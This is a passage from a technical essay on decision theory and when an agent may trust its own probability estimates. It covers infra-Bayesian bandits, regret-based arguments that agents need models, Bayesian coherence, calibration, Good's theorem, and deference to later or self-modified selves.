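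Computation is a further obstacle. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds for some natural classes of such hypotheses but gave no fast algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak now have one for a case in which rewards and constraints are linear. For each action, it keeps a set of the average outcomes that the evidence so far indicates are possible, and enlarges the set when it observes something outside it. The set starts out small, so its worst case is too favourable, which leads the agent to try new actions much as Rmax does. The simplest version has regret of order T^(2/3), and a refined one reduces this to about √T, the best possible rate. They also show that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would prove that P equals NP.

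*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this type and tests it on a choice between two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 with 70% probability, and the other does so with 30% probability. In risky worlds, the 70% lever also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky.

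| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

So worst-case reasoning was far better than a badly wrong prior, no better than a correct one in dangerous worlds, and about a hundred times worse in median regret when the worlds were mostly safe. The online discussion *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* defends worst-case reasoning as merely reflecting the wish to prove lower bounds on what an agent will earn. That is a good reason for someone who needs such a proof, but an agent with good evidence that its world is safe would have much higher regret if it reasoned this way.

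### From low regret back to beliefs

Hedge does well without beliefs, but only at a single repeated decision. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what must happen inside an agent that does well at many different tasks. Each task is a bet on what the agent would observe after a series of actions. If an event has probability p, the best bet succeeds with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Regret here is how far the agent's success rate falls below that best rate, as a fraction of the best rate.

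Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the agent bets against it with probability w. Its success rate is then 0.9 − 0.8w, so its regret is 0.8w/0.9, or about 0.89w. An agent with a regret of 5% therefore bets the wrong way less than 6% of the time. When a bet is close to even, a mistake barely lowers the success rate, so an agent can have low regret and still often bet the wrong way. Nayebi therefore assumes that a reasonable share of the bets are clear-cut, and that the right answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. If half of all bets have a probability below 40% or above 60%, an agent with an average regret of 1% gets these clear-cut bets wrong at most 6% of the time.

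The agent also needs a memory. Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. Turning left leads to its charger 90% of the time in one corridor and 10% of the time in the other. If nothing in the robot's memory distinguishes the corridors, it must bet the same way in both, and its average regret is at least 44%. A robot with lower average regret must remember something about how it reached the corridor.

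These results show that the agent distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, but not that it has accurate probabilities. Nayebi proves that perfect betting at even odds doesn't reveal them, since an agent can make the same bet whether the event's probability is 60% or 90%. To find the probabilities, we have to offer the agent a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced and an average regret of 0.1%, the probabilities implied by the agent's choices typically differ from the true ones by at most about seven percentage points.

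A related theorem covers agents that can see the full state of their world. If such an agent has low regret on tasks with many steps, an observer can recover the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. The theorem assumes that these probabilities stay fixed and that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. An agent can have low regret on single-step tasks without an accurate model.

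This conclusion is partly built into the tasks. Each one is a bet on a prediction, so it would be surprising if an agent could win consistently without anything that worked like a prediction. The theorems are more informative about how accurate the predictions must be. An agent that faces the same two options every day can manage with Hedge's weights. If it has to make many different choices about the same world, with varying thresholds, it needs something close to correct probabilities, at least for the events its choices depend on. But the theorems show that good decisions require good beliefs, so an agent can use them to conclude that its present beliefs are good enough to act on only if it already knows that its regret is low.

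## Whether a coherent agent needs any further guarantee

Many Bayesians would say that coherent beliefs are enough for an agent to act on its own estimates, and that it does not need to know that its regret is low or to have any other learning guarantee.

### The case that coherence is enough

According to this view, an agent's probabilities reflect all of its uncertainty, including its doubts about its own models. Suppose an insurer's model gives a 1% chance of a flood next year. The insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the chance of a flood is 10%. The insurer's own probability is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

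If someone warns the insurer not to trust the 1.9%, the insurer can ask whether it is too high or too low. If there is reason to think it is too low, the insurer should raise it. If it seems as likely to be too high as too low, the insurer should keep it. Either way, the insurer acts on its own probability, and once it has taken every doubt into account, it has no remaining reason to distrust that probability.

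The argument for maximising is similar. An action's subjective expected utility is the agent's own assessment of how good the action is, all things considered. Any rule that can recommend an action with lower expected utility can therefore recommend one the agent considers worse. Maximising still allows caution, because an agent that dreads ruin can give it a very low utility, and if it would be wise to gather more evidence first, doing so has the highest expected utility.

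In an online debate about the optimizer's curse, a critic of this view asked why it should be nonsense to say of a degree of belief, "P is my credence, but should I trust it?" The critic didn't know whether the procedures that produced P reliably tracked reality. A defender replied that P is already the person's credence, so the worry amounts to saying that their credences have nothing to do with their credences.

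The defender gave an example to show that coherent probabilities can also express how well supported a belief is. Two people think there is a 50% chance that Pepsi's shares will beat the market next month. One knows nothing about the company, while the other has spent a week talking to its staff and has found as much good news as bad. If an insider then explains why the company is undervalued, the first person might move to 55% and the second only to 51%.

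The defender is right about a decision that can't wait, since both people then have the same reason to buy or not to buy. If they can talk to the insider first, the conversation is worth more to the first person. But this doesn't answer the critic, because someone who had spent the week talking to liars, and believed them, would be just as hard to persuade as the second person.

### The complete class theorem

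Demski's essay *Complete Class* presents the complete class theorem, which he considers the best justification for Bayesian decision theory. He prefers it to Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with incoherent probabilities would accept a set of bets sure to lose money. Those arguments depend on hypothetical bets, while the theorem concerns the results of decisions an agent actually faces.

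Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop without knowing whether the year will be dry or wet.

| Crop | Earnings in a dry year | Earnings in a wet year |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 2 | 2 |
| Rice | 1 | 10 |
| Millet | 10 | 1 |

Neither rice nor millet is better than maize in both kinds of year. But a farmer who tosses a coin to choose between rice and millet earns 5.5 on average in either kind of year, so planting maize is a mistake whatever the weather. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule, including randomised ones, does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, if there are finitely many states and actions, the admissible rules are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

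The proof is geometric. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its average earnings in a dry year and in a wet year. Randomising between rules makes the points between them achievable too. If a rule is admissible, no achievable point is better than it in one coordinate and at least as good in the other, so a straight line can separate the achievable points from the better ones. The slope of this line gives the prior. No prior makes maize optimal, but tossing a coin between rice and millet is optimal for a farmer who thinks dry and wet years equally likely, because the line through those two crops gives equal weight to both kinds of year.

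This is a good reason not to plant maize, and it doesn't assume that the farmer already has probabilities. But as Demski notes, it is an argument only for having some prior. A farmer who is 90% sure of a dry year expects 9.1 from millet and 1.9 from rice. Planting millet is admissible, but if the year is wet, the farmer earns 1, while a neighbour who violates the theorem's standard by planting maize earns 2.

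### Software, bad priors and certainty of success

The defender's reply to the critic works only if P is someone's full credence. As Demski argued in 2019, the prior that designers give a program isn't anyone's full credence. The designers can ask whether to trust P, as they would with any software, and coherently answer no. Likewise, an analyst who multiplies ten guesses in a spreadsheet doesn't have to believe the result.

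Agents that do act on their full credences can also do badly. The agent that kept buying tickets on a fair coin was coherent, and so was the one whose dogmatic prior kept it from trying the better lever. A subjective Bayesian can correctly reply that neither agent had a better option according to its own credences, which may show that neither was irrational. But the same is true of every coherent agent, so it doesn't help someone decide which of them to trust with their savings.

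Dawid showed that a coherent forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) raises a similar objection about finding the truth. Suppose an agent sees the binary digits of a number one at a time and says after each digit how likely it is that the number is rational, meaning that its digits eventually repeat. Belot counts the agent as successful if its probability eventually stays at or above 50% for a rational number, or below 50% for an irrational one.

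Suppose the agent starts with a 50% probability that the digits are fair coin tosses and a 25% probability that they are all zeros, and divides the other 25% among all the other repeating sequences. After ten zeros, it is more than 99.8% sure that the number is rational. If the digits then begin to look random, its probability that the number is rational will eventually fall below 50%. But some rational number begins with whatever digits the agent has seen, and if the digits match that number for long enough, the probability will rise above 50% again. By switching back and forth forever, someone could construct a number for which the probability never settles.

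Belot proves that any agent that stays open-minded about the question fails in this way on topologically "typical" sequences. Yet the agent assigns probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails. Bayesians can admit that some tasks are hopeless, such as finding out from a coin's tosses whether it is a nickel or a dime. But they must be as confident of succeeding with the rational numbers as they are of estimating a coin's bias, which is far easier. Belot concludes that Bayesianism requires a kind of arrogance.

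Bayesians have several replies. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022), Huttegger argues that most of the worry disappears if we consider a large but finite number of observations. The agent in the example is certain that it will settle eventually, but for any particular digit, even the billionth, it assigns some probability to still being on the wrong side of 50%. This seems enough to clear coherent agents of arrogance about any decision they will actually make. *Pride and Probability* shows that success is topologically typical for several natural classes of questions, although every sufficiently complex class contains some for which it is not. Other Bayesians drop the rule of countable additivity, which extends the addition of probabilities to infinitely many events. Without it, an agent may assign positive probability to its own failure.

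### Rational people with bad records

If rationality requires only coherence, a bad record does not prove that someone is irrational, though psychologists often assume that it does. In a typical study, they ask people which of two cities is larger and how confident they are, and conclude that people are overconfident if their confidence exceeds the share of right answers. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, ran such a test with about 200 Americans, who were 79.8% confident on average but right only 68.0% of the time. Dorst argues that such results are weaker evidence of irrationality than they seem, because rational people will often be miscalibrated too.

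In one of his examples, an urn contains 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed coins. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. Before the draw, the rational probability of heads is 60% for each toss. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so heads will come up either ten times or never. A rational person can therefore be certain that their probabilities for these tosses will be badly miscalibrated. They can still act on the 60%. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if a toss lands heads costs 0.55. Buying one for each toss before the draw will gain 4.5 with a probability of 60% and lose 5.5 with a probability of 40%, for an average gain of 0.5.

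The urn is unusual because the tosses depend on one another, but miscalibration can be predictable even when events are independent. Dorst imagines Bianca, who can tell exactly how biased a coin is from its markings. The coins' chances of landing as she predicts are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and she always states the true chance. Across all her tests, she is perfectly calibrated. But on tests where only 60% of her predictions come true, her average confidence is 72.7%, and where 90% come true, it is 77%. A test may turn out hard because it includes many nearly fair coins, which Bianca notices, or because the coins happen to land against her predictions, which she can't foresee. So she looks overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, even though she judges every coin's bias correctly.

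Dorst's participants showed the same pattern more strongly. On the questions that most people found hard, their average confidence was 75.1%, but only 45.2% of their answers were right. On the easy ones, their average confidence was 84.7% and 92.1% of their answers were right. Perfectly rational people with the same scores would also have been miscalibrated, though less so, which means that comparing the participants with perfect calibration overstates how far they were from rational.

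Calibration can still be good evidence of rationality if the observer knows nothing relevant that the person didn't know. Suppose someone was 80% confident in each of 50 answers. An observer thinks the average confidence this person should have had is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 60% to 99%, and counts the person as substantially overconfident if that average is below 75%. If 70% of the answers are right, the observer's probability of substantial overconfidence should rise from 37.5% to 78%. But if the observer has also learned that the test was tricky, so that even rational answers would be right ten percentage points less often than expected, the same score should lower this probability to 22%.

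Dorst agrees that calibration scores show how wrong someone's past judgements were and can help them do better. For an agent deciding how to act, this use usually matters more. Someone who was 80% confident and 68% right should be less confident on similar questions in future, even if each answer was perfectly rational when they gave it.

### Starting from calibration instead

Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, reverses the Bayesian order and tries to justify maximising expected utility by calibration. He treats probabilities as the outputs of prediction methods, such as a weather model or a doctor's table of risks, and does not require them to be anyone's degrees of belief. Predictions p_1, …, p_d are calibrated on a finite set of events if

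Σ p_i = Σ y_i,

where y_i is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. In other words, the predictions add up to the number of events that happen.

Overall calibration is not enough if some events matter more than others. Suppose a bank makes 90 loans on which a default would cost $1,000 and 10 on which it would cost $100,000, and predicts a 10% chance of default for each. It expects nine small defaults and one large one, at a total cost of $109,000. If there are eight small defaults and two large ones, the predictions are perfectly calibrated over all 100 loans, but the cost is $208,000.

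Höltgen therefore requires calibration on each set of outcomes with the same utility. The agent's expected utilities then add up to exactly the total utility it receives. If the condition holds for two policies, the one with the higher expected total will actually receive more utility. The proof only rearranges sums and works even in a world where nothing is random. Coherence also follows from calibration here. For example, if someone's predictions of rain over 100 days add up to the number of rainy days, and their predictions of no rain add up to the number of dry days, then all the predictions together must add up to 100. Höltgen derives the other rules of probability in a similar way.

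Unlike Savage's theorem and the complete class theorem, this gives the agent a reason to maximise expected utility that concerns what it will receive. But the condition is about events that haven't happened yet, so Höltgen supports it with a result about samples. If predictions are too high by an average of 20 percentage points over a large population of cases, fewer than 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 will have an average error below five points. A good record is therefore evidence that future predictions will be good, as long as the past cases resemble a random sample of all cases.

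The condition also becomes stricter as the agent compares more policies. With d yes-or-no decisions there are 2^d combinations of choices, and comparing all of them would require perfect foresight. Höltgen admits that calibration is too much to hope for if an agent makes only a few very serious decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, and suggests that the agent may then be sensible to be more risk-averse. A subjective Bayesian would apply the same rule to a single choice of treatment as to a thousand decisions about carrying an umbrella, but could not promise the patient that the rule will work out well even on average.

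### Good's theorem

A coherent agent can also question an estimate in advance, by asking now whether it should act on the estimates it will have later. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers to ignore free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and that Janina Hosiasson had done so in a 1931 paper.

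The traveller in the earlier example could pay $10 for insurance that refunds a $500 fare. Now the traveller can also check the weather forecast first, for free. The chance of a storm warning is 10%. The chance of cancelling is 5.5% with a warning and 0.5% without one, which averages to the original 1%. Without checking, the traveller declines the insurance, for an expected gain of $0. After a warning, buying it has an expected gain of 0.055 × 500 − 10 = $17.50, so checking the forecast is worth 0.1 × 17.50 = $1.75.

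In general, let SEU(a | e) be the expected utility of action a after evidence e. Then

max over a of Σ P(e) × SEU(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × max over a of SEU(a | e).

The left side is the value of choosing one action now, and the right side is the value of choosing after seeing the evidence. Someone who has seen the evidence can still take the action they would have taken without it, or switch to a better one.

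Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes cases where the theorem's conclusion is false. Someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense should not find out beforehand who the villain is, even for free. In another case, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would choose without evidence about the contents, and puts $1 in that box. A note names the box with the money and is right 90% of the time. Someone who ignores the note can count on the full dollar, while someone who reads it will take the box it names and get 90 cents on average. Schwarz assumes here that the person judges actions by what they cause. Learning something changes how good the options are in the first case, and makes the person's choice harder to predict in the second.

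### Deferring to a later self that may be wrong

Good also assumes that the agent's later self will update by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility. An agent that doubts its own reasoning can't be sure of this, so it needs some other way to decide whether to defer to its later self. Many philosophers have proposed a principle called Reflection, under which an agent that defers to an expert, possibly its own later self, should give a claim probability p on learning that the expert does.

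Dorst shows in *Evidence* that Reflection fails if the expert may be unsure of being the expert. Suppose Tom and Imani have the same evidence, and exactly one of them has responded to it rationally. They know each other's opinions. Imani is certain that she is the rational one, while Tom gives this a probability of 50%. Now suppose Tom learns that the rational person gives a probability of 50% to "Imani is the rational one". According to Reflection, he should give it 50% as well. But only Tom gives it 50%, so he must be the rational one, and he should give it a probability of zero.

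A common repair is to adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning what its own opinions are. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is too weak. Suppose an agent thinks A and B equally likely and knows that its later self will give only 20% to whichever is true. If the later self learned its own probabilities, it could work out the truth from them, so the agent satisfies the repaired principle. But if a correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the later self will bet on the wrong option and lose every time, while the agent would break even on average by betting now.

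They propose that deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision, to let that person's opinions settle it. This allows the expert some self-doubt. If the later self gives A 90% when A is true and gives B 80% when B is true, the agent should let it decide, even though it is never certain of the right answer. Dorst and colleagues prove that the agent has this preference for every decision exactly when

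E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t, where E is the agent's own expectation. So if the agent learns that its later self values an action at 5 or more, it should itself expect at least 5 from that action.

In *Evidence*, Dorst had conjectured that it was enough to trust the expert's probabilities, including conditional ones. The 2021 paper refutes this with an example with three possible states. The agent gives them probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and a bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. The later self will value the bet at 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the state, so it will always accept, but the agent expects to lose 0.26. The agent trusts its later self's probabilities but shouldn't let its later self decide about this bet, because trustworthy probabilities don't guarantee trustworthy expected-utility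 estimates. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors concerns only probabilities, so it doesn't by itself justify leaving every decision to a later self.

Even the stronger principle depends on the agent's present probabilities, so an agent that is wrongly convinced its judgement will improve will leave its decisions to a later self that makes worse ones.

### Agents that could rewrite themselves

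*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers agents that could change how their later selves decide. An agent trusts a later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they respond to each observation in the way that looks best by their original beliefs, without first updating on the observation.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete plan for every possible observation at once. If payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behavior, any plan that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and doesn't have to trust a separate later decision. It is also unrealistic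 to expect a powerful agent to make all its choices in advance.

A second version chooses one response at a time and may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that it will press green the other time, pressing red is worth $4 in expectation and pressing green $2, so it presses red. It would rewrite its other self to press green if it could.

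To rule this out, the second theorem assumes that if a plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. Demski and colleagues call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

In the paper's third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. It knows that its later choice will be the one with the highest expected utility by its original beliefs, but it need not know which choice that is. The theorem allows each self-modification to affect only one other decision and still assumes that the agent's decisions don't conflict. It also requires a condition the paper calls Faith in Joint Argmax, which is that the agent expects at least as much utility from "whatever my calculation selects" as from the best specific combination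 of actions.

Demski and colleagues consider this assumption "rather strong" and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Someone who has learned about the optimizer's curse may have good reason to reject it. Suppose a chess player sees a move that wins 60% of the time, but knows from experience that when they think longer, they often talk themselves into a mistake that looks clever, and the moves they choose win only 55% of the time. This player would do better to play the move they see now.

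The theorem also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, which can lead to paradoxes of self-reference. Demski and colleagues hope to avoid these by building on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent acts on its original beliefs. They would therefore need a way for the agent to benefit from later calculations without giving up the commitments that make the theory attractive.
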